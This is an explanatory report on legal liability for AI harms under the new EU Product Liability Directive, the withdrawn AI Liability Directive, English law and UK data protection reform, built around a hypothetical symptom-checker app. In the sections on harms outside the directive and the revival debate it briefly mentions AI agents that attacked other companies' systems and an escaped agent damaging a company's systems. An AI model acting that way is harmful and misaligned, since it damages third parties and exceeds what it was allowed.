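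The directive does not specify how many illnesses a symptom checker may miss before it is defective. Doctors miss some too, and nobody can reasonably expect perfection. Under Article 7, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. But if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A symptom checker is similar in that people use it to find out whether they are in danger, but it works from vaguer evidence than smoke. A court that took the comparison seriously might treat many missed illnesses as signs of a defect, while another might find a defect only if the miss rate were unusually high.

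The patient could use the app's higher miss rate in her ethnic group as evidence that the app was unsafe, because its developer offers it to that group as much as to anyone else. Her compensation would be for the injury.

Later claimants may have less to prove, since Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The recital does not mention software, but copies of the same version of an app are more alike than physical products from the same series.

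### Disclosure and presumptions

Under the 1985 directive, the patient had to prove the defect and the causal link largely with whatever evidence national procedure let her obtain. Under Article 9 of the new directive, once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. She might present her messages to the app, its advice and her eventual diagnosis, then ask for the developer's test results for the version she used.

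The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the developer to present evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs. The developer also has a right to evidence from the patient. Both rights cover only evidence the other side already has, which affects which records a developer will want to keep.

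EU countries are implementing the disclosure rules differently. Denmark's draft law lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not and also rules out fines for refusing to disclose (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Even without fines, developers have a reason to comply, because a developer that fails to disclose faces a presumption that its product is defective.

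Article 10 contains that presumption and several others. The claimant still has to prove her case, but each presumption lets her establish part of it by proving something easier.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Example with the app |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its test results |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The app lacks a logging function that the law requires |
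| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | The app tells someone with crushing chest pain to rest |
| The claimant establishes a defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it | Causal link | This version often misses the illness, and hers went untreated |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts cannot tell from the records why the app advised rest |

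The developer can rebut any of these. It might show that the patient saw a doctor the same day and received the same advice, so the app made no difference.

The presumption for excessive difficulty may be the most useful to people harmed by AI. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify it, and the patient does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, but this is meant to be easier than meeting the usual standard of proof, which in many countries is a high degree of probability.

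How much the directive's presumptions help claimants will depend on national courts. The directive does not define "excessive difficulties" or "obvious malfunction", and Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although recital 48 expressly aims to avoid a reversal. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe excessive difficulty in less demanding terms than the directive does. The directive does not expressly allow that variation, so the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. Both firms advise businesses and have some reason to emphasise the risks. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

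### Defences and contracts

A developer can escape liability for a defective app by proving one of the defences in Article 11, such as that the defect probably did not exist when the product was released. This defence would be generous for software, which changes constantly, so the directive removes it when the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control, including from a missing safety update.

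The development risks defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Under recital 52, it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the developer knew. Suppose the patient's illness causes different symptoms in her ethnic group. If one published study had described the difference, the defence would probably fail even if nobody at the company had read it. If no researcher could have found the difference, the defence could succeed in Germany but not in Finland. Freeman and colleagues list Germany among nine countries that are keeping the defence, while Finland has long disallowed it and would continue to do so under its draft.

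Mistakes by other people do not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a nurse at the surgery carelessly agreed with the app's advice, the patient could still recover full compensation from the developer. But a court could reduce the patient's compensation for her own carelessness, such as ignoring a clear instruction to seek help when her symptoms got worse.

A claimant normally has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

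Under Article 15, neither the developer's terms of service nor national law can exclude or limit its liability to the patient. But the ban protects only the injured person, so the developer can still require a surgery to agree to reimburse it.

A separate rule protects small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a small company's defective component into a product cannot recover the compensation from that company if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The patient can still sue the small company directly. The German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and the German government explained that existing contract law made it unnecessary.

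### From four successful claims to twelve

Suppose that four of the 20 people the untested app injures each year receive full compensation under the old law and twelve do under the new one, so that *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. These figures illustrate where the change comes from and are not estimates.

| Stage | Old law | New law | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured by the untested app | 20 | 20 | |
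| Find out that its advice played a part | 14 | 14 | Neither directive requires anyone to tell them |
| Bring a claim | 9 | 13 | Software is clearly a product |
| Establish a defect | 6 | 12 | Disclosure and presumptions of defect |
| Establish the causal link and receive payment | 4 | 12 | Presumed causal link |

When *q* is 0.2, the developer skips the safety work. Under the new law, skipping the work would cost the developer £600,000 and doing it would cost £540,000, so the developer does the work and injuries fall from 20 to 8.

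The developer gains only £60,000 from the safety work, so a small change could reverse that result. A *q* of 0.6 is already optimistic, because it requires twelve of the fourteen people who find out about the app's role to win. If courts read the presumptions narrowly and only nine win, *q* falls to 0.45 and the developer skips the work again. It would also skip the work if its contracts passed a quarter of the compensation on to surgeries. *q* can rise above 0.7 only if more patients find out that the app was involved, because better rules of evidence don't help people who never suspect it.

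The margin is wider if the safety work also makes a court less likely to find the app defective. The calculation assumes that patients injured by the tested app win as often as those injured by the untested one. But a court might decide that the tested app is as safe as anyone could expect, and the developer would then owe nothing for the eight remaining injuries. In that case the break-even *q* is 0.3, as it is under negligence. Whether a developer can count on this depends on how many illnesses courts think an app can miss and still be safe.

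Group claims may help people with small losses. The directive lets someone sue on behalf of many injured people, and Jones Day expects this, together with the growth of third-party litigation funding, to increase the number of cases. A £300 loss that is not worth a lawyer's time may be worth pursuing for 2,000 people at once, if it results from a kind of harm the directive covers.

Published judgments should also make *q* easier to predict. Countries must publish final rulings by their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. But there are no rulings yet, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will clarify when software errors lead to compensation.

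### Where the directive has become national law

A patient can sue a company only under the national law that implements the directive, and many member states will miss the 9 December deadline for passing such a law.

Reed Smith's survey from late summer 2026 found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the new Product Liability Directive. Germany has since joined them. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the bill on 8 October and that the act appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but on 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had not introduced a bill.

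| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The table shows each country's position in late summer, except for Germany and Austria. Some countries have probably made further progress since then. The Netherlands and Slovakia, for example, expected to adopt their laws in the autumn.

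In a country that is late implementing the directive, courts should interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. An Austrian patient might therefore have to rely on a statute from 1988. The delay affects safety as well as compensation. If half of the app's users live in countries where *q* is 0.6 and half in countries where it is still 0.2, the average is 0.4, below the break-even point of 0.5, so the developer would leave the app untested for everyone, including users in Germany. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app of his own, advises Austrian developers to act as if the new law already applied. That advice makes sense for a developer that expects to sell the same version for years.

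### Harms outside the directive

Recital 24 of the directive excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. The directive can still cover a physical or medically recognised psychological injury that discrimination causes.

Most privacy harm is outside the directive too. The developer may have to pay to restore a user's private health diary if a fault in the app deletes it, but a user whose diary is published by the fault has to seek compensation under the EU's GDPR, which the directive does not change.

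Purely financial loss may be the largest category of loss that the directive does not cover. An AI agent that makes a bad investment injures no one and destroys no property. ActuIA contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, but the directive would not change who bears those losses.

Businesses cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. If an escaped AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would need another legal basis for its claim. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover some harm from systems still being tested.

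Countries can still let people claim compensation for these harms through negligence, contract or equality law, but claimants under those laws do not get the directive's help with disclosure and proof.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have filled part of this gap by helping people bring fault-based claims under national law. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page on the proposal's history, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. They could also have presumed a causal link, which the defendant could rebut.

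Suppose a surgery uses the app to decide who gets an appointment first, and poor training data make the app rank patients from one ethnic group too low. One of these patients gives up waiting and pays £150 to see a private doctor, who finds nothing wrong. She has lost money and probably suffered discrimination, but she cannot claim under the product liability directive because she was not injured.

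In a fault-based claim against the developer, she would have to prove that it broke a duty, perhaps by failing to check its training data. She would also have to prove that this failure affected her ranking and that the ranking led to her loss. The effect on her ranking is very hard to prove, because she would have to show how a properly trained system would have treated her. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that effect if she proved the other two points and showed that the failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the result. If the app counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, disclosure could also have helped her prove the breach of duty.

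Under the proposal, national law would still have determined which losses were compensated. If it did not compensate someone for a purely financial loss, making causation easier to prove would not have helped them. But the proposal could have supported claims against careless deployers, who are usually not liable under the product liability directive.

Easier proof would again have affected safety through *q*. Suppose the app's errors also cost patients £400,000 a year in needless private fees, and a fix costing £100,000 would prevent all of it. The developer breaks even on the fix if it would otherwise pay for a quarter of the loss. If *q* for this kind of harm is 0.1, the fix saves the developer only £40,000, so it leaves the fault alone. If easier proof had raised *q* to 0.3, the fix would have saved £120,000 and been worth making.

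The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it formally did so that October. MEPs on the legal affairs committee had disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed common rules at all. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection. But the Commission acted before the main votes. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP leading the Parliament's work on the directive, had planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for early 2026. Poland, which then held the Council's presidency, had also wanted to continue work on the proposal.

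Supporters of withdrawal could also point to overlap with the product liability directive, which already gives injured patients disclosure and presumptions. This argument is good for injuries, but not for the woman who paid £150. The AI Act does not fill that gap. It imposes duties on AI companies and lets authorities fine them, but it does not give victims a right to compensation.

The argument about burdens on companies is stronger. A developer would have had to defend fault-based claims under 27 national laws while adapting to both the new product liability rules and the AI Act. Even a developer that had taken proper care might have spent heavily on disclosure and lawyers to prove it. The Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

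Withdrawing the proposal leaves those 27 national laws in place, though, and they may develop in different directions. A September 2024 study by the Parliament's research service had recommended a directly applicable regulation on liability for all software, partly to prevent fragmentation. It also recommended covering general-purpose AI systems and considering a combination of strict and fault-based liability. Such a law would have been more demanding for developers than the proposal, but it would have given them a single set of rules to plan for.

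### The dispute over reviving it

The European Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, during a debate on a global framework for AI. The centrist parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, split over it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people hold the manufacturer liable and nobody calls the charger innovative.

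Her comparison works best for harm that the EU has already dealt with. Once the new product liability rules apply, an AI system that injures someone or burns down a house will come under the same law as the charger. The gap is in harms that chargers do not cause, such as refusing someone a loan because of their ethnicity.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. This is an argument that safety rules can substitute for a separate liability law. They can make one less necessary if authorities enforce them well, but the argument is weaker while important parts of the Act are delayed, and even full enforcement would not compensate anyone who is harmed.

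Some of the pressure for new rules comes from recent incidents in which AI agents attacked other companies' systems. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a narrower framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged might do little about such cases, because its main aim was to help claimants prove fault under existing national law.

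National parliaments may act before the Commission does. On 9 November, Dassen (2026) put a motion to the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, on a legal framework for liability when AI models cause damage. The product liability directive would prevent the Netherlands from making its strict liability rules for defective products tougher than the EU's, except where the directive permits it. The Netherlands could still change its fault-based rules, and if it did, a developer selling across the EU would have one more national law to follow.

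## What UK liability law makes a developer pay for

In England, what a patient injured by software has to prove may depend on how she received it. She can rely on strict liability if the software came inside a physical device, but if she downloaded it, she probably has to show that the developer was careless. The Law Commission has proposed ending this difference and making defects easier to prove, but none of its proposals is law. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

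### Why a downloaded app probably falls outside the 1987 Act

Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must pay for death or injury that the defect causes. According to the legal guide The Legal 500, the producer must also pay for damage to private property if the damage exceeds £275, and the Act sets no upper limit on compensation. The producer is usually the manufacturer, but a company that imports the product or puts its own brand on it can also be liable.

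The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Electricity is intangible and Parliament named it separately, which suggests that "goods" alone means physical things. English decisions on other legislation support this reading. In 1996 a Court of Appeal judge said that a disk carrying a faulty program counts as goods but the program by itself does not. In 2018 the same court held that downloaded business software was not goods under the rules that protect commercial agents. The Supreme Court referred that case to the EU's Court of Justice, which took the opposite view in 2021. A judge could therefore still apply the 1987 Act to downloads, but the patient would have to win that argument before the court considered the app's advice. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) identified potential "liability gaps" in the current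 regime.

Claims over physical products are hard to win as well. In 2018 the High Court ruled against 312 people who had received metal hip implants, because they could not prove that the implant's failure rate was materially worse than those of other implants. They at least had data from a national register of joint replacements, whereas nobody keeps a register of the illnesses that symptom checkers miss. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants, told the Law Commission that the challenges of claims under the Act are "now so formidable" that people increasingly sue in negligence or contract instead, even though Parliament passed it to spare them the difficulties of doing so.

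### What a claimant must prove in negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody intended (*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the statement's main conclusion that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special liability regime. This is a judgment about whether existing legal principles apply to AI, and it does not address how often injured people would win.

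The statement does not bind courts, but it may influence them. There are few judgments on AI harm so far, and courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker, a lawyer whom the drafters consulted, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

A patient who sues the app's developer for negligence must show that it owed her a duty of care. SCL reports that the Taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI, and thinks developers of task-specific applications may often owe one. The Taskforce considers the companies behind general-purpose models less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that someone else failed to test properly. So the symptom app's developer probably owes the patient a duty, but the company that supplied the underlying model may not. Under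 the EU directive, she could sue both if the model was defective.

She must then prove that the developer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent developer, for example by never comparing the system's error rates between ethnic groups. English courts already require each side to disclose documents that damage its own case, so she should be able to get any test results once the claim is under way. If the developer ran no tests, she can use that as evidence of carelessness.

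To prove causation, the patient must show that proper testing would have led the app to give her different advice, and that acting on that advice would probably have prevented the damage. The second part can be hard to prove. In *Gregg v Scott* (House of Lords, 2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. If an illness usually kills people however early doctors find it, a developer whose app missed every case might owe very little. The same rule limits claims over physical devices, because the 1987 Act does not relax it.

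A patient who paid for the app may have a claim in contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content sold to consumers to be of satisfactory quality, and a buyer can claim damages without proving carelessness. But if a court treated the app's advice as a service, she would have to show a lack of reasonable care. If the app was free or her surgery paid for it, she may have no claim in contract.

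She might also sue the surgery. The Taskforce thinks professionals can be liable for choosing unsuitable AI tools or failing to check their output, and even for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement also includes more on non-delegable duties, which an organisation such as a hospital still owes when it hands the work to someone else. These rules improve her chances of compensation but don't necessarily raise the developer's *q*.

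### The same software as a download and in a device

Suppose the developer sells its software both as an app and inside a home health monitor that it makes itself. Each version injures 20 people a year if the developer does no safety work. Someone injured by the app has to sue in negligence, while someone injured by the monitor can sue under the 1987 Act, in negligence or both ways. The figures below are invented.

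| Stage | Download | Built into a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Injured by the untested software | 20 | 20 |
| Find out that its advice played a part | 14 | 14 |
| Bring a claim | 8 | 10 |
| Prove carelessness or a defect | 5 | 8 |
| Prove the causal link and receive payment | 4 | 7 |
| Share of harm paid (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Putting the software in a physical casing adds 0.15 to *q*, although the software is equally dangerous without one. The real difference may be smaller if Hausfeld is right about how hard claims under the Act have become.

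Neither figure is necessarily high enough to make the developer do the safety work. For the download, skipping the work costs the developer £200,000 a year in compensation, while doing it costs £300,000, even though a careful developer then owes nothing in negligence. For the monitor, skipping the work costs £350,000, while doing it costs £440,000 if people injured by the tested monitor win as often as those injured by the untested one. If courts instead accepted that the tested monitor was as safe as people could expect, the developer would pay only the £300,000 for the work, so it would choose to do it.

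If another company builds the monitor, the 1987 Act clearly makes that company liable as the manufacturer, but the software developer is liable as the maker of a component only if its software counts as goods. The developer's *q* may then be little higher than it is for the download, unless its contract with the manufacturer requires it to share the cost.

### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission would put the app and the monitor under the same rules. Most of its proposals resemble those in the EU directive, though a few are broader or narrower.

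| Subject | Law Commission's provisional proposal | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Software and AI systems however supplied, and the design features of social media and other online platforms | Software and AI systems, but not information; platform design features not mentioned |
| Supply | Any form of delivery, including download, with clearer rules on products modified after supply | Any form of supply; whoever substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control counts as its manufacturer |
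| Liable persons | Adds fulfilment companies, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives | Includes all three, though marketplaces only in limited circumstances |
| Defect | A clearer and more structured test | The safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, with a list of factors to consider |
| Proof | A rebuttable presumption of defect and a way of sharing risk where proof is exceptionally difficult | Several rebuttable presumptions, covering both defect and causation |
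| Damage | Adds lost or corrupted data and property with mixed private and professional use, with new rules on psychiatric harm | Covers lost data, mixed-use property and medically recognised psychological harm |
| Defences | Keeps the existing ones, updated for digital products | Similar defences, but countries may drop the one for development risks |
| Final time limit | Restarts after a substantial modification by a producer; 25 years for latent harm | Restarts after a substantial modification; 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear |

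The proposal on platforms could apply well beyond AI. A feed designed to keep people scrolling might itself count as a product, and whether someone it made ill receives compensation could then depend on the new rules on psychiatric harm.

Making marketplaces liable would help patients whose app comes from a foreign company with no UK assets. If an app store counted as a marketplace, it might have to pay in the developer's place, which would give it a reason to ask for test results before listing a medical app. Whether it counted would depend on how Parliament defined a marketplace.

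The EU directive also includes a specific right to disclosure, which is not among the Law Commission's key proposals. English claimants need such a right less than claimants in many EU countries, because English courts already order disclosure routinely. English judges can also draw conclusions against a party that withholds documents, although they do not have to presume a defect.

### When nobody can prove what happened

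The Law Commission's presumption of defect is meant for cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. For instance, the patient might show that the app gave dangerous advice when no expert can explain why it did. Suppose this presumption and the wider definition of a product let 11 of the 20 injured people win, whichever version they used. That would raise *q* to 0.55, so skipping the safety work would cost the developer £550,000 and doing it would cost £520,000. The developer would do the work, but would save only £30,000 by doing so.

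The proposal to share risk is more unusual. It could, for example, make the developer pay each patient in proportion to the chance that the defect caused her injury. Suppose all 20 patients sue, and testing would have protected 12 of them, but nobody can tell which 12. Each patient then has a 60% chance of having been injured because of the defect. Under the ordinary rule, a court willing to rely on that statistic could award all 20 full compensation, £1 million in total. If testing would have prevented only eight injuries, the chance falls to 40% and none of the patients would get anything, even though the failure to test caused £400,000 of harm.

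Proportionate payment would cost the developer £600,000 in the first case and £400,000 in the second. Both sums equal the harm that testing would have prevented, so the developer would have the right incentive in both cases. But a patient who could have recovered her full loss would get only part of it. The House of Lords applied proportionate liability in 2006, when it held that employers who had exposed workers to asbestos were each liable only for their share of the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer. Within months, Parliament reversed the decision for that disease so that victims could recover their full loss from any one of the employers responsible.

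The development risks defence may need more than a digital update. Under the 1987 Act, it protects a developer if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The EU version applies only if nobody could have discovered it. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a complaint that the British wording was too generous, because nothing showed that British courts would apply it differently. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings, so the wording could matter more in future. If a symptom app missed an illness because it differs in the patient's ethnic group, a single published study of that difference would probably defeat the EU defence. An English developer could argue that nobody expects makers of symptom apps to read such studies. If a court accepted this, companies would benefit when nobody in their industry looked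 for the problem.

### What claimants and industry want

Easier proof helps claimants only if they can afford to sue. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project* (2026) describes group litigation over products as "too expensive", "too complex" and "too slow", and says a case may depend on whether a litigation funder thinks it is worth backing. Hausfeld asked for the reform of the 1987 Act to include a way to bring collective claims. The Law Commission is examining consumer class actions in a separate project, so Parliament could adopt every product liability proposal and still leave small injuries uncompensated. The think tank IPPR argues in *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* that UK civil procedure reinforces corporate power.

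Businesses worry about the cost of new liability and its effect on innovation. The law firm Weightmans expects that reform could make claims easier to bring, and hopes that manufacturers will still be able to innovate "as dynamically as possible". The Law Commission has some sympathy with this concern, since the terms of reference for its review include promoting innovation as a consideration.

In the example, the proposals would raise the developer's yearly cost for the app from £200,000 to £520,000, an increase of £1.60 for each of its 200,000 users. Most of the £520,000 would pay for safety work that prevents £600,000 of harm, so the higher cost is not in itself a reason to reject reform. Industry has a stronger objection about the eight injuries that remain. If courts treat every missed illness as a defect, the developer must pay for errors it cannot prevent, and it may withdraw an app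 that does more good than harm. A clear test for defect would reduce that risk and help insurers set premiums.

### Cyber breaches and the remaining gaps

Parliament kept the divide between physical and digital products when it passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act in 2025. The Act lets ministers make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a tangible item, so ministers cannot use it to set standards for software supplied on its own. Medical device rules may cover the symptom app, but many other AI systems have no equivalent rules. The lack of mandatory standards could also weaken a liability reform, because breaking one is among the easier ways to establish a defect under the EU directive.

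In the October 2026 Budget, the government committed to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", building on the Law Commission's review. Martin reports that ministers have not said whether they want a right to sue, legal duties on software companies or both. One option is to extend a law that has imposed basic security requirements on consumer smart devices since 2024.

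Much of the harm from cyberattacks is financial loss to businesses, which neither the 1987 Act nor the Law Commission's key proposals would compensate. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. If poor security let an attacker change the symptom app's advice, an injured patient might have a claim under a reformed Act, but a surgery that had to close for a week would not. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, has argued that companies know how to build secure products but lack enough commercial incentive to do so. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making vendors liable and says liability would stifle innovation. In the US, similar proposals stalled for years over how to define the standard of care.

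The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found liability and redress inadequate, and suggested in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, and a digital rights framework with protections and remedies. A statutory duty would raise *q* if injured people could sue for a breach, because they would no longer have to establish a duty of care. If only a regulator could enforce it, the developer could be fined, but patients would be no more likely to win compensation.

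The committee also found that the UK lacks mandatory incident reporting. Requiring such reports could help the six injured people in the example who never learn that the software played a part. None of the Law Commission's key proposals would help them directly. The committee concluded that no single approach would be enough and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

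## What data protection reform allows and forbids

Loosening data protection law can make AI systems safer or more dangerous, depending on which rules change. The UK relaxed several of its rules in February 2026. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, but none is law yet.

Some data protection rules make safety work harder. Hospitals hold the diagnosed cases that the symptom app's developer needs for testing, but they collected those records to treat patients. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London broke data protection law by giving about 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind, Google's AI company. The records were meant for testing the safety of an app that warns doctors about kidney injury, but patients would not have expected that use.

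Other rules require safety work. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and what it will do about them. Large-scale use of health data requires one. The risks include physical harm, so an assessment of the app should cover missed illnesses. But the developer does not have to measure the app's miss rate in any particular way or publish the result, and a careless assessment may go unnoticed until a regulator asks for it. The duty to keep data secure also requires some testing of the app's defences, but not of its medical advice.

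Other rules expose errors by letting people ask for a copy of their data and, in some cases, for an explanation of an automated decision and a chance to contest it. These rights can raise *q*, because a patient who learns what the app did with her answers is more likely to bring a claim and win.

| Effect on safety work | Main rules | Changes in the UK's 2025 Act | Changes in the EU Council's drafts |
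|---|---|---|---|
| Raise its cost | Limits on reusing data, keeping it and using special category data | Easier reuse for research, including commercial research | Easier use of data for AI and research; new rules on pseudonymised data |
| Compel it | Impact assessments, security | Impact assessments kept | Common EU lists and templates for impact assessments |
| Expose errors | Access, explanation, the right to contest a decision, notices of data breaches | More automated decisions allowed, with safeguards; limits on searches for access requests; a duty to handle complaints | Fewer breach notices; easier refusal of excessive access requests |

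When a reform relaxes several of these rules at once, one change can cancel the safety benefit of another. Suppose nine of the 20 people injured by the untested app receive full compensation, so that *q* is 0.45, below the break-even point of 0.5. If a reform makes test data cheaper and cuts the cost of the safety work from £300,000 to £240,000, the break-even point falls to 0.4 and the developer does the work. But if the same reform also weakens patients' rights to information, so that only seven of them receive full compensation, *q* falls to 0.35 and the developer skips the work.

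### Automated decisions under the 2025 Act

Until February 2026, a UK organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if the person had given explicit consent, the decision was necessary for a contract, or the law authorised it (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which let organisations rely on almost any lawful reason, including their own legitimate interests, as long as they provide safeguards. The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

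The rules cover automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. For example, they apply when a surgery lets an app alone decide who sees a doctor. It is less clear whether they cover advice that a patient at home is free to ignore.

But the app uses health data, and Article 22B keeps most of the old restrictions for special category data. The surgery needs the patient's explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Otherwise it must show a substantial public interest, and either that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the law requires or authorises it. Consent must be freely given, and a patient who cannot book an appointment without using the app has little choice. So the best-known part of the reform changes little for medical AI. It matters more for software that shortlists job applicants or approves loans without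 using sensitive data.

The safeguards in Article 22C are information about the decision, a chance to respond to it, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Repeating a privacy notice would not provide enough information under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to the law firm Slaughter and May, because people need to know which aspects of their own case influenced the result. A patient who learns that the app gave no weight to the numbness she mentioned can object before the mistake harms her, and her objection alerts the surgery to the fault.

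These duties fall on the surgery because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. But the surgery cannot explain a decision unless the developer has built the app to record what influenced it, so they also put some indirect pressure on the developer.

A surgery can avoid Articles 22B and 22C by having a nurse review each case. Under the draft guidance, the nurse would need to understand the system's logic and limitations and act before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks would not count. A real review should catch some errors, but the patient loses her specific right to an explanation, a gap that Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. If the nurse approves whatever the app recommends, the patient gets neither a proper check nor, in practice, an explanation, unless someone can show that the review was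 a formality.

The ICO consulted on this guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and planned to publish the final version in the summer, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. It was also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The final guidance may differ from the draft. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Ministers can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C.

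### Reusing data and asking for it

An organisation that collected data for one purpose can normally use it for another only if the two are compatible. Article 8A of the UK GDPR, added by the 2025 Act, lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including scientific research. According to the official notes to the Act, research qualifies if it can reasonably be described as scientific. Hogan Lovells expects the change to give UK organisations considerably more room to reuse data for AI development than the EU's GDPR allows.

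A study of how an illness presents in different ethnic groups would probably qualify. A routine check that the app's latest version still works might not be research. For that, the developer could rely on another item in Article 8A, which covers reuse of data to ensure that an organisation follows the data protection principles. One of those principles is fairness, and an app that gives some patients worse advice is arguably unfair to them. But Article 8A does not mention accuracy tests, so relying on this argument would be legally risky.

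The developer still needs a lawful reason for the new use. If it originally relied on its users' consent, it will usually have to ask them again before using their data for research. Hospitals also owe their patients a duty of confidentiality that the Act does not remove. The reform makes some test data cheaper to obtain but leaves the storage limitation rule in place.

The Act also affects patients who want evidence. Before deciding whether to sue, a patient can ask an organisation for a free copy of the personal data it holds about her, including her messages to the app and its replies. The organisation now only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search, and can pause the deadline while it waits for details it needs from her. Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says that these limits mostly put the ICO's earlier guidance into statute, and that an organisation needs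 solid grounds to rely on them. The app's record of her conversation should be easy to find, but searching every internal email about her case might be disproportionate.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to have a process for handling complaints about how they use people's data. Some of those complaints may reveal faults the developer did not know about.

### What the abandoned bill would have removed

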